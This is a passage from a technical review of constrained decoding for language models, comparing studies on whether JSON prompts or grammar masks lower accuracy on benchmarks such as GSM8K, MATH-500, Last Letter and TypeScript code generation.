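A mask can also hide refusals that would otherwise leave a survey without a result. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models to place each model on a map of national cultures. Llama-3.1-8B always declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B declined the one on national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. A mask that permitted only the numbers on the scale would have given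 both models positions, and nothing would have distinguished those positions from the other ten.

Forcing an answer makes more sense when the aim is to predict people's answers rather than to describe the model, because the model's reluctance to state its own opinion is of no use in that task. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting ten models to predict the political answers of individual Americans and Germans from their personal details. Forcing the model to pick an option inside a small JSON object was among the most accurate methods, and clearly better than reading first-token probabilities on three of the four surveys. It was also far less sensitive to the order and labelling of the options.

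### When the format has no place for "I don't know"

If a constraint doesn't allow a refusal or an admission of ignorance, the model can't produce one, however probable it was. Suppose a program uses a model to extract a delivery date from an email that doesn't contain one. Without the constraint, the model would write that the email gives no date 95% of the time, invent a date 3% of the time and output the JSON value `null` 1% of the time. If the schema requires a date, the program always gets an invented one, and exact conditioning gives the same result.

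Permitting `null` only partly helps. The mask redistributes probability by token, not by meaning, so the 95% it removes doesn't all go to `null`, even though `null` means the same thing. In this example, `null` gets 25% and the invented date 75%, if the model finishes both equally reliably. To shift the rest to `null`, the prompt has to state that `null` stands for a missing date, which changes P itself.

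A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, describes a model filling a schema with default values such as 1970. One reply recommends a schema with two alternative shapes, one for the data and one for reporting insufficient information. A program can then detect missing information instead of receiving an invented date that it can't distinguish from a real one. For surveys on divisive topics, *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) favours an explicit option to decline over a middle category, because human respondents choose the middle both when they moderately agree and when they are undecided.

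Safety refusals override the schema, and commercial interfaces handle them separately. OpenAI returns the refusal in its own field, outside the object the schema describes, so a program has to check that field before relying on the schema. OpenAI's current guide lists this as an advantage because software can detect the refusal without interpreting prose.

These provisions cover requests that the model declines on safety grounds. A reply saying that a date is missing or a question can't be answered is ordinary output, so the developer has to provide for it in the schema. When a developer runs a model with an open-source mask, the developer also has to provide for safety refusals, because the mask blocks any refusal that the grammar doesn't include.

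## Whether the prompt or the mask lowers accuracy

When a developer asks for JSON in the prompt and also turns on a mask, either change could make the answers worse. The samplers described earlier can correct only the effect of the mask. Two studies from 2026 tried to separate the two effects and reached opposite conclusions.

### The 2024 claim and the replies

The dispute began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, concluded that format restrictions weaken a model's reasoning. They compared free-text answers with answers to prompts that asked for JSON, XML or YAML, and with answers from "JSON mode", a setting in the model's interface or serving software. In a fourth condition, the model answered freely and then converted its answer to the format. They wrote nine versions of each prompt and had another model, Claude 3 Haiku, extract the final answers.

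The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and on Last Letter, a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several names.

| Task and model | Free text | JSON by prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GSM8K, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
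| Last Letter, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Last Letter, Llama 3 8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

Much of JSON mode's sharp drop in accuracy comes from the order of the fields. On Last Letter, every GPT-3.5 response put `answer` before `reason`, so the model gave its answer before writing any reasoning that could have improved it. If a schema fixes that order, even exact sampling from the conditional distribution puts the answer first.

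A format prompt can also lower accuracy without a mask. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt specified the JSON fields, and about 60% of those outputs failed to parse. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying fields, accuracy was 87.0%.

Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's schema enforcement, and the large losses disappeared. With the schema enforced, accuracy was 91.7% on GSM8K (94.6% in free text), 86.1% on Last Letter (83.1%), and 81.8% on a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them (82.9%). Enforcing the schema did at least as well as asking for JSON in the prompt on all three tasks. Most of these differences are within the variation between prompt versions.

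On classification tasks, a restricted format often raised accuracy. When choosing among 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the right diagnosis 41.6% of the time in free text, 60.3% with a JSON prompt and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented mistakes in selecting one.

The company behind the Outlines library objected to the study. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the prompts were not comparable. The free-text prompt for Llama 3 8B spelled out its format, while the JSON-mode prompt said only that the model must use "the tool", without mentioning JSON or its fields. Kurt wrote a new Last Letter prompt with a matching example, and accuracy was 73% without a mask and 77% with one. In Kurt's versions of the other two tasks, structured output scored 78% on GSM8K and 44% on object tracking, compared with 77% and 41% without it.

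These gains are small. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so a four-point gain is six more correct answers. Kurt's mask also required an answer of exactly four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers. The prompt mattered far more than the mask, since JSON mode had scored below 10% with the old prompt.

Kurt also showed how much the score depends on the method used to extract the answer. On one set of recorded free-text outputs, accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns.

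Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, defended part of the original claim. Gemini's enforced schemas had scored poorly because Google's Python library sorted the fields alphabetically, which put `answer` before `reasoning`. Castillo renamed `answer` to `solution`, which put it after `reasoning`. Accuracy with an enforced schema then came within two points of free text on GSM8K and Last Letter, but a gap remained on object tracking.

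| Object tracking, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Free text | JSON by prompt | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 97.2% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| Three worked examples | 92.7% | 98.4% | 85.0% |

Castillo's enforced version applied the mask and also moved the schema from the prompt to the model's settings, so either change could have lowered accuracy. Castillo left out forced function calls, which also make Gemini fill in a fixed set of fields, because the order of the fields couldn't be controlled. A newer version of Google's library seems to have fixed the field sorting.

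*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* later tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks and confirmed that the outcome depends on the task, with ordinary metrics showing gains, losses or no effect. The paper sets out five possible causal structures, including one in which only the instruction affects the output, one in which only the format does, and one in which neither does.

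### One prompt, with and without the mask

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the instruction from that of the mask on a larger scale. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500 (500 competition mathematics problems), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The output formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a place for reasoning before the answer. They compared three runs for every combination of model, benchmark and format.

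1. The prompt gives only the task, and the model answers in free text.
2. The prompt also shows the grammar and two examples in the required format, but there is no mask.
3. The prompt is the same as in the second run, and the mask is on.

The format prompt causes the drop in accuracy from the first run to the second, and the mask causes the drop from the second to the third. An answer counted as right if its content was right, even if its format was invalid.

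Lee and colleagues report that the format prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The individual results they list average to 4.7 points for the prompt and 1.6 for the mask. They also applied McNemar's test, which uses the questions that two runs answered differently, to each of the 72 combinations. They found a statistically significant effect in 39, and in 36 of those the prompt alone had a significant effect. The mask had a significant effect in 15, including three where the prompt did not.

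The count of 36 out of 39 understates the mask's effect, because it includes any combination that loses a little accuracy from the prompt, even if it loses much more from the mask. How the loss is split between the prompt and the mask also depends on which is applied first. Lee and colleagues left out a run with the mask and no format prompt because it produced incoherent output, so the mask's effect on accuracy is small only if the prompt has already prepared the model for the format.

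The prompt seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. Formatted outputs were shorter than free-text answers to the same question 71% of the time, and the median change was 162 fewer tokens. Where the length changed most, in either direction, more than 40% of answers that had been right in free text became wrong. This pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask.

Turning on the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, averaged over all versions of the format prompt, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Lee and colleagues conclude that better samplers can recover only a small part of the lost accuracy.

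That conclusion does not quite follow, because the comparison is between the masked distribution and P, not the conditional distribution. Suppose that half of a model's outputs are valid, and that the valid ones are right 70% of the time and the invalid ones 50%, so P scores 60%. If the masked model also scores 60%, the mask seems not to lower accuracy, yet rejection sampling, which draws from the conditional distribution, would score 70%. The 1.6 points are the net effect of turning on the mask, and a better sampler could recover either more or fewer points.

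### Where the mask cost more

The mask lowered accuracy more than the prompt did on MATH-500 with JSON output. The table gives the points of accuracy lost relative to free text, averaged over three versions of the format prompt.

| Model | Free text | Lost with prompt only | Lost with prompt and mask | Added by the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | 6.8 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 9.1 | 15.6 | 6.5 |
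| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | 4.7 | 3.9 | −0.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | 6.3 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | 11.9 | 22.8 | 10.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

On average, the prompt lowered accuracy by 6.6 points here, and the mask lowered it by another 4.3. The mask had its largest effect on SmolLM3, the smallest model, when the prompt contained examples but not the grammar. Its accuracy fell by 4.0 points without the mask and by 24.2 with it.

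Lee and colleagues also tested four commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher on average in JSON than in free text, whether or not the provider enforced the schema. Averaged over all formats, GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four, lost 5.2 points with format prompts and 8.0 with enforcement. Some recent models lose almost no accuracy in JSON, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether this comes from training on structured output or from general improvement.

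The fourth model, GPT-5.4 nano, handled JSON well, but its accuracy fell sharply when the interface enforced a grammar for another format. On MATH-500 in XML, its accuracy fell 2.7 points with the prompt alone and 59.4 points with the grammar. With the grammar, it stopped doing the calculation and filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and grammar, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON.

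### A study that blames the mask

Reddy and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on MATH-500, using six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and found that the mask caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The JSON object held a list called `steps` followed by an `answer`, so the models could also reason before answering.

| Model | Free text | Format prompt | Format prompt and mask | Added by the mask |
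|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 23.2 |

The format prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and the mask lowered it by a further 9.4 to 27.6. On the same benchmark and format, the other study found a roughly similar drop from the prompt (6.6 points, compared with an average of 3.1 here) but a much smaller one from the mask (4.3 points, compared with 19.7 here).

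Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the model giving little probability to what the mask permits, but part of the KL divergence they use to measure this would be present for any sampler that produces only valid outputs.

In another experiment, they kept the mask on throughout and changed only how strict the schema was. When the GSM8K answer had to be an integer instead of a string, accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the 1.5B model and by 18.6 points for the 3B model. The second figure may be too high, because it starts from 81.58%, which is the 7B model's score in their main results. The 3B model scored 73.24% there, and from that starting point the drop would be about 10 points.

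### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Reddy and colleagues propose a remedy called draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a draft answer without the mask. The software then adds the draft to the prompt, and the same model or a smaller one writes the structured output with the mask on. The draft makes the required format much more probable. For the 1B model, the average permitted mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

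Averaged over six models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose from 32.9% with an ordinary mask to 43.5%. On GSM8K, the two smallest models gained most, with the 1B model rising from 15.2% to 39.0% and the 1.5B model from 49.4% to 73.9%. The 14B model rose from 86.4% to 95.2%. Running MATH-500 in batches on one GPU took 13% longer for the 7B model.

Some of the gain comes from the extra text. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, the 1.5B model's gain on MATH-500 shrank from 23.2 points to 3.4, though its drafts were then very short. The second stage turned at most 3.3% of wrong drafts into right answers.

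The software can also write several drafts and keep the final output with the highest mask weight W. With five drafts, the 3B model scored 47.0% on MATH-500 using this method and 50.0% using a majority vote. A high W means the mask interfered little, which is only indirect evidence that the answer is right.

Lee and colleagues tested the same idea, which they call two-turn generation. Compared with writing the formatted answer directly, this method significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format and worsened two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before writing a single formatted answer had a higher average gain of 9.2 points but significantly worsened 11 combinations.

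Two-turn generation restored less of the lost quality on writing tasks. A judging model rated text written under a LaTeX prompt 4.8 to 15.7 points lower than free text. Writing freely and then converting the text reduced this loss but rarely removed it, and the scratchpad did not reliably help.

A draft gives the model room to reason and also makes the format more probable, so it would help under either explanation. A developer can therefore use a draft without knowing which study is right about the mask, but the success of drafts can't settle the dispute. A draft also replaces P with the distribution that follows the draft, so it does not bring outputs closer to the original conditional distribution.

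### What could explain the conflict

The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Lee and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3, OLMo 3, SmolLM3, Nemotron 3 | Qwen2.5, Llama 3 |
| Place for reasoning | one block of text | a list of separate strings |
| Masking engine | LLGuidance | XGrammar |
| Scoring without the mask | right in any format | right in any format |
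| Scoring with the mask | right in any format | apparently right and valid |

The scoring is the only difference whose effect is visible in the published numbers. Reddy and colleagues describe their comparison as one of answer accuracy, but its masked scores are identical to those in their main results, where an output must be both right and valid. The main results also apply this strict rule to a format prompt without a mask. Under this rule, the 7B model scores 40.4% without the mask and 43.6% with it. Its unmasked score is 71.2% when any format is accepted. Across the six models, the mask's effect under the strict rule ranges from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 3.4.

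This doesn't rule out the mask as a cause of lower accuracy, because the strict rule counts right answers in broken JSON as wrong. Few masked outputs were invalid. In a separate timing test, between 91% and 98% of them followed the schema, so invalid outputs alone can't account for most of the loss.

A mask changes an output only if the model would otherwise have broken the format. If the two unmasked scores for the 7B model describe the same outputs, about 31% of its outputs were right but invalid. With the mask, only about three of those 31 percentage points were still scored as right. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 44% of unmasked outputs were invalid, but masking lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. So either the mask in the other study turned nearly all the right answers it changed into wrong ones, or the scoring failed to recognise right answers inside the JSON.

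Results from converting drafts give some support to the second possibility. Copying an answer from a finished draft takes no mathematics, yet in four models tested by Reddy and colleagues, only 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to correct final answers. When Lee and colleagues converted free-text MATH-500 answers to JSON with the mask on, average accuracy was 0.9 points higher than in free text. However, when Reddy and colleagues had Qwen2.5 1.5B convert drafts from a DeepSeek reasoning model, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.6%, so their scoring could recognise most of those answers.

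The same DeepSeek model lost 12 points of accuracy when it reasoned freely and the mask applied only to its answer. The loss arose after the model finished reasoning, which again suggests a problem with writing or reading the answer.

Scoring rules can create a large apparent loss in accuracy. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with a program that compared expressions, and found that formatting lowered accuracy by an average of 10.1 points. The program wrongly rejected answers such as "864" when the reference was "864 in²", and did so more often for formatted outputs. When they used a language model as the judge, the loss fell to 6.6 points. Reddy and colleagues do not specify how they matched mathematical answers.

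JSON's treatment of the backslash could explain both ruined and unrecognised answers, though neither study tested it. Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, where commands begin with a backslash. In a JSON string, a backslash starts an escape code, so a literal one has to be doubled. `\sqrt` with a single backslash is invalid because `\s` is not an escape code, so a mask would forbid the `s` and force the model to continue with something else. `\frac{14}{3}` is valid, but `\f` is the code for a page break, so a program reads the answer as a page break followed by "rac{14}{3}".

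Lee and colleagues' results partly fit this conjecture. In JSON, the mask lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on MATH-500, but by only 0.4 on GPQA and 1.6 on ZebraLogic, where the answers are single letters. Without Nemotron, whose unmasked outputs collapsed with some prompts, the mask lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.4 points in LaTeX, 3.2 in Markdown, 5.2 in JSON and 6.5 in XML. LaTeX is the natural notation for mathematics, while their XML grammar forbids the signs < and > inside the text, which rules out ordinary inequalities. Backslashes therefore can't explain all of the loss, but a mask may do the most harm when it forbids characters needed for the reasoning.

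On GSM8K, under the strict rule, the mask raised the scores of five models in the study by Reddy and colleagues, but the 14B model's score fell from 91.1% to 86.4%. Escaping probably can't explain the drop, because the answers are plain numbers. A mask never lowers the probability of a valid output, and a drop of that size on about 1,300 questions is unlikely to be chance. The engine may have forbidden outputs that the scoring accepted, or some other setting may have differed between the runs.

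The remaining explanations are also conjecture. The newer models may have had more training on JSON. The mask lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by 27.6 points and Qwen3-8B's by only 6.5, but the two figures come from different studies. The engines may differ in the whitespace or tokens they permit, and forbidding bridge tokens lowered one model's accuracy by more than 30 points in an experiment described earlier. The layout may matter too, because a list of steps makes the model close one string and open another after each step. Le's experiments showed that renaming the reasoning field alone can change accuracy by more than ten points. No study has yet swapped the engine or the schema while keeping the models and scoring the same.

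### What a clean test must hold fixed

A test of the mask has to use the same model, prompt, token limit and sampling settings with the mask on and off. The prompt should show the exact schema that the mask enforces, including its field names, with the reasoning before the answer. Turning on a commercial provider's structured outputs may also change the prompt, since some providers add their own instructions to it.

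Researchers should score both sets of outputs the same way. A judge can compare the content of each answer with the reference without knowing whether a mask was on, and researchers can report the number of valid outputs separately. To test the conjecture about backslashes, they could repeat the experiment with answers that need no escaping, or count how many correct answers change when a program reads the JSON. Running a second engine on the same schema would show whether the loss of accuracy comes from masking in general or from one particular engine.

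Isolating the distortion requires comparing masked outputs with rejection samples from the same prompt, not just with unmasked outputs. The difference in accuracy between the masked outputs and the rejection samples is the part of the loss that a better sampler could recover. When about 56% of outputs are valid, as in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, rejection sampling would need only a few attempts for many questions, though far more for some.

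## The argument that a mask can only help

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a mask cannot lower accuracy if the prompt and the required format stay the same. They blame the prompt for the losses that other researchers attribute to masking, and support this view with a short proof. The proof is correct, but some masks in use violate its assumptions.

### What the proof compares

Given a prompt and some reasoning that the model has already written, let w be the correct final answer, and assume that w is valid. The masked model gives w the probability P(w) / W(w). Since W(w) is at most 1, the mask never makes w less probable, and it makes w more probable if it removes a token with positive probability at any step of w.

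If several answers are correct, none of them becomes less likely, so accuracy still can't fall. The conclusion also holds for greedy decoding, where a mask doesn't change any output that was already valid.

The proof compares the masked distribution with P, so it doesn't address distortion. The same proof works for the conditional distribution, which divides by P(valid), also at most 1. In the "a" and "ba" example, both distributions improve on P whichever output is correct.

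| Correct answer | Unconstrained | Masked | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6% | 60% | 93.75% |
| ba | 0.4% | 40% | 6.25% |

A developer who compared the mask only with the unconstrained model would see a large gain in both rows. They would have to compare it with rejection sampling to see that the mask loses about 34 percentage points when "a" is correct and gains about as many when "ba" is correct.

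### Right answers in the wrong format

The unconstrained scores in this table are low because 93.6% of the model's outputs are invalid and count as wrong. The proof relies on this scoring rule. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without a mask, but half of its correct answers are in a format that the constraint rejects. With the mask, all of its answers are in the required format and 50% are correct. The mask then raises the score from 30% to 50% if invalid answers count as wrong, but lowers it from 60% to 50% if any format is accepted.

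The rule has a large effect on the results of Nguyen and colleagues. When they asked Gemma 2 9B for JSON on GSM8K without a mask, only 0.2% of its outputs parsed and its accuracy was 0%. With the mask, its accuracy was 86.7%. One common failure in their experiments was a correct JSON object inside a Markdown code fence, a pair of markers that many programs strip off. They concede that counting these outputs as wrong may seem harsh, but argue that anyone who accepts code fences should add them to the schema, because otherwise the mask excludes outputs that the scorer would accept.

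*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which the mask changes the content of an answer. The correct answer is 89000, and the model would write "89,000". The mask forbids the comma, and the model writes "890000", with one zero too many. A strict scorer counts both "89,000" and "890000" as wrong, so the mask appears harmless, but a human reader would have accepted "89,000".

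The strict rule makes sense when another program reads the output and accepts only one form. *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021) describes such a system, in which GPT-3 rewrites a request in a fixed wording that software can turn into a query. Without a mask, GPT-3 wrote "meeting whose label is important", and with one it wrote "meeting that is important". A person would accept either phrase, but only the second follows the fixed wording.

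### Answers without room to reason

The proof also treats the model's reasoning as fixed. If the mask is on from the start and the schema has no field for reasoning, the model has to answer at once. Suppose that without a mask, a model reasons before answering 99% of the time and is right in 95% of those cases. The other 1% of the time it gives a bare answer, and is right in half of those cases. A mask that permits only bare answers raises the probability of a correct bare answer from 0.5% to 50%, which is consistent with the proof. But for a user who would have accepted the reasoned answers, accuracy falls from about 95% to 50%.

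*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some problems a better model cannot make up for the missing reasoning. The proof applies to transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with a fixed number of layers and a constraint that permits only a finite set of outputs, such as yes or no. Earlier work showed that a circuit of constant depth can simulate one step of such a model. A model that has to answer in one step can therefore solve only the problems these circuits can solve, a class called TC⁰.

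Deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one given point to another is probably outside this class. If so, no such model can answer correctly for every graph when it can write only yes or no. A transformer that can write intermediate steps can solve the problem, because each token can record one step of an ordinary algorithm. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a grammar can preserve this ability if it leaves room for reasoning before the answer, although their proof uses a model built for the purpose.

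The theorem concerns graphs of unlimited size, so it does not predict how much accuracy a real model loses on a question of ordinary length. It also doesn't settle what happens when the set of valid outputs is infinite, as it is for any schema with a free-text field. The limit comes from the small set of valid outputs rather than from masking. Exact conditioning doesn't avoid it, because computing the conditional probabilities of a fixed list of short answers also takes only a fixed number of model steps.

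CRANE is also the name of the paper's decoding method. The model writes freely until it produces a marker that opens a formal expression, and the software then applies the mask until the closing marker. The paper tested nine models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with variables in place of names and numbers. Each model had to produce a formula, and a solver checked whether it was equivalent to the reference. The table gives the average accuracy over the nine models.

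| | No mask | Mask on formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| Reason first | 31.6% | 36.7% |

The mask helped more when the model could reason first. The constraint also limited formulas to the variables in the problem, which may explain some of the gain. For example, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30% to 33%, even though 95% of its formulas were syntactically valid with and without the mask.

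On FOLIO, a set of English arguments to translate into formal logic, the ordinary mask was on from the start, but its grammar let the models reason in comments. Masked generation did better than free generation for all three models, by 0.5 to 9.4 points. CRANE added another 2.9 to 6.9 points. Masking the whole output therefore doesn't have to hurt reasoning if the grammar leaves room for it.

### Restricting answers to plausible ones

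Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes the layout but allows any text as the answer. A validity constraint also excludes answers that cannot be right, such as a three-letter answer to a Last Letter puzzle with four names. A reasoning constraint prescribes part of the reasoning.

They tested ten models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and used an eleventh to extract answers from free text. The tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter, a harder version of Last Letter with eight names, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The table gives accuracy on the original Last Letter task when the model reasons freely and the mask applies only to a short JSON answer at the end.

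| Model | No mask | Format only | Format and exactly four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Average of all ten | 64.6% | 66.2% | 74.5% |

The format constraint raised the average by 1.6 points, and the four-letter rule raised it by another 8.3. Llama 3 8B gained the most from the rule, at 17.4 points. With greedy decoding and strict scoring, the format constraint could not have lowered any model's score on either Last Letter task, and it did not. That result therefore tests the software rather than the claim that masks are harmless.

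The gain from the four-letter rule comes from answers that don't match the model's own reasoning. In one case, the model correctly lists the letters o, y, a and a, but without the mask it then writes "oya". The mask prevents it from stopping after three letters, so it writes "oyaa". In another case, the unmasked model writes "H E N E", and the mask prevents the spaces. A simple clean-up program could have removed the spaces but not restored the missing letter.

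The experiments also give some evidence that the format mask does not damage reasoning. SmolLM3 solved 0.2% of the puzzles when it had to reason inside a JSON field, with or without the mask, and 53.6% when it reasoned in free text first. The mask can't have caused that difference, which fits the view that the format prompt causes most of the harm.

Geng and colleagues measured similar gains with Llama 3.1 8B and four masking engines. They used the prompts Kurt wrote in reply to Tam and colleagues, and their JSON objects had a reasoning field before the answer. The constraints limited the answer to letters, one of five options, or a number, depending on the task.

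| Engine | Last Letter | Object tracking | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 50.7% | 52.6% | 80.1% |
| XGrammar | 51.2% | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| llama.cpp | 52.0% | 52.6% | 82.4% |
| Outlines | 53.3% | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| Guidance | 54.0% | 55.9% | 83.8% |

None of the engines scored below the unmasked model. The gains are small, and although the engines enforce the same rules, their scores differ from each other by about as much as they differ from the unmasked model's. Geng and colleagues suggest that Guidance did best because of token healing. The Guidance project publishes the benchmark, so a replication by another group would be useful.

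A mask that forbids the answer the model prefers lowers accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When they instead allowed only substitutes for those words, such as "Good" and "Enjoyable" or "Bad" and "Critical", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though the scoring accepted any substitute with the right sentiment. The proof does not apply here because the mask excludes outputs that would have been right.

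Using a mask to force each model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think step by step" had mixed results for a similar reason. The mask excludes every solution that begins differently. On GSM8K, it changed the accuracy of seven models by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On AIME 2026, three of four models gained 1.1 to 2.4 points, and Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6. The AIME differences may be due to chance, because the competition has only 30 questions and scores varied by several points from run to run.

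### Constraints on types in code

In programming, a constraint can exclude many wrong answers without any knowledge of the task. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) studied TypeScript, whose compiler rejects programs that use a value of the wrong type. Of the compilation errors their six models made, only 6% were syntax errors, which an ordinary grammar can prevent, and the other 94% were type errors.

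The mask tracks the declared variables and their types. Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but the function needs a string. The software searches for operations that would turn a number into a string, so it permits `.toString()` and forbids a comma, which would pass the number unchanged.

The mask reduced compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and by 52% on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, when the models wrote new programs or translated existing ones from Python. The share of new programs that passed their tests rose by only 0.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the model and benchmark, but the gain was 2.7 to 10.9 points when the models repaired programs that had failed to compile.

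These results come from an experiment in which the mask can't lower the score. The software does not support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues first generated every program without a mask and kept the ones that compiled. They used the mask only to regenerate the failures, so the results don't show whether it would have blocked correct programs. Some failed programs might also have compiled on a second attempt without the mask.

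The design is still a sensible way to use an incomplete mask, because a compiler can check a finished program quickly. But the design doesn't measure what happens when the mask is always on.

### When the mask rejects correct programs

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran that missing test in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. They applied the same type mask to every program generated by the same six models. The table gives the share of HumanEval programs that passed all tests, averaged over ten runs at a temperature of 0.1.

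| Model | No mask | Type mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% |

Every model did worse with the mask. The two models also tested on MBPP lost 5.5 and 9.4 points. At higher temperatures the mask again lowered correctness, except in two cases where the difference was not statistically significant.

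If the mask had permitted every correct program, the proof would rule out such losses, except those from programs that ran out of time because masking is slower. Only 3.5% of Qwen2.5's masked programs ran out of time or tokens, but its score fell by 10 points, so running out cannot explain the whole loss. Biagiola and colleagues therefore took 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without a mask and that compiled, and ran them through the mask's type checker. The checker rejected 982 (23%).

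One of the rejected programs calls a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the mask does not. With the mask on, the model writes `is`, can't continue with `Palindrome`, and instead completes the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks whether a value is not a number. The program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself after such a substitution until it reached the limit.

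This failure combines exclusion with distortion, as in the earlier PyTorch case. The mask rules out the program the model was writing, then gives nearly all the probability to an unlikely continuation of a name the model has already begun. A sampler that followed the conditional distribution could not produce the original program either, but it would often avoid starting the name with `is`, and might write the palindrome check directly in the loop. We don't know how much accuracy this would recover. Rejection sampling would also be slow on some problems, because fewer than one in ten of Gemma 2 2B's programs passed the checker on 37 of the 159 HumanEval problems.

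Biagiola and colleagues also trained two of the models, rewarding any program that passed the type checker, whether or not it solved the problem. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, the training raised the masked score from 72.3% to 77.6% and left the unmasked score almost unchanged, at 82.0%. For Gemma 2 2B, the two scores became nearly equal, but mainly because the unmasked score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%.

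They then tested how a grammar's completeness affects the result in TOML, a simpler language used for configuration files. TOML consists mostly of lines such as `name = "value"`, and a grammar can cover its whole syntax. They wrote one complete grammar and several that each forbid an optional feature, and gave three models 100 tasks. The table gives the share of outputs that matched the reference.

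| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before the equals sign | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, since about 40% of its unmasked outputs were invalid. It made no difference to the largest, which rarely makes syntax errors. Forbidding comments did no harm, but forbidding a single optional space, which doesn't change the file's meaning, made the largest model fail almost every task.

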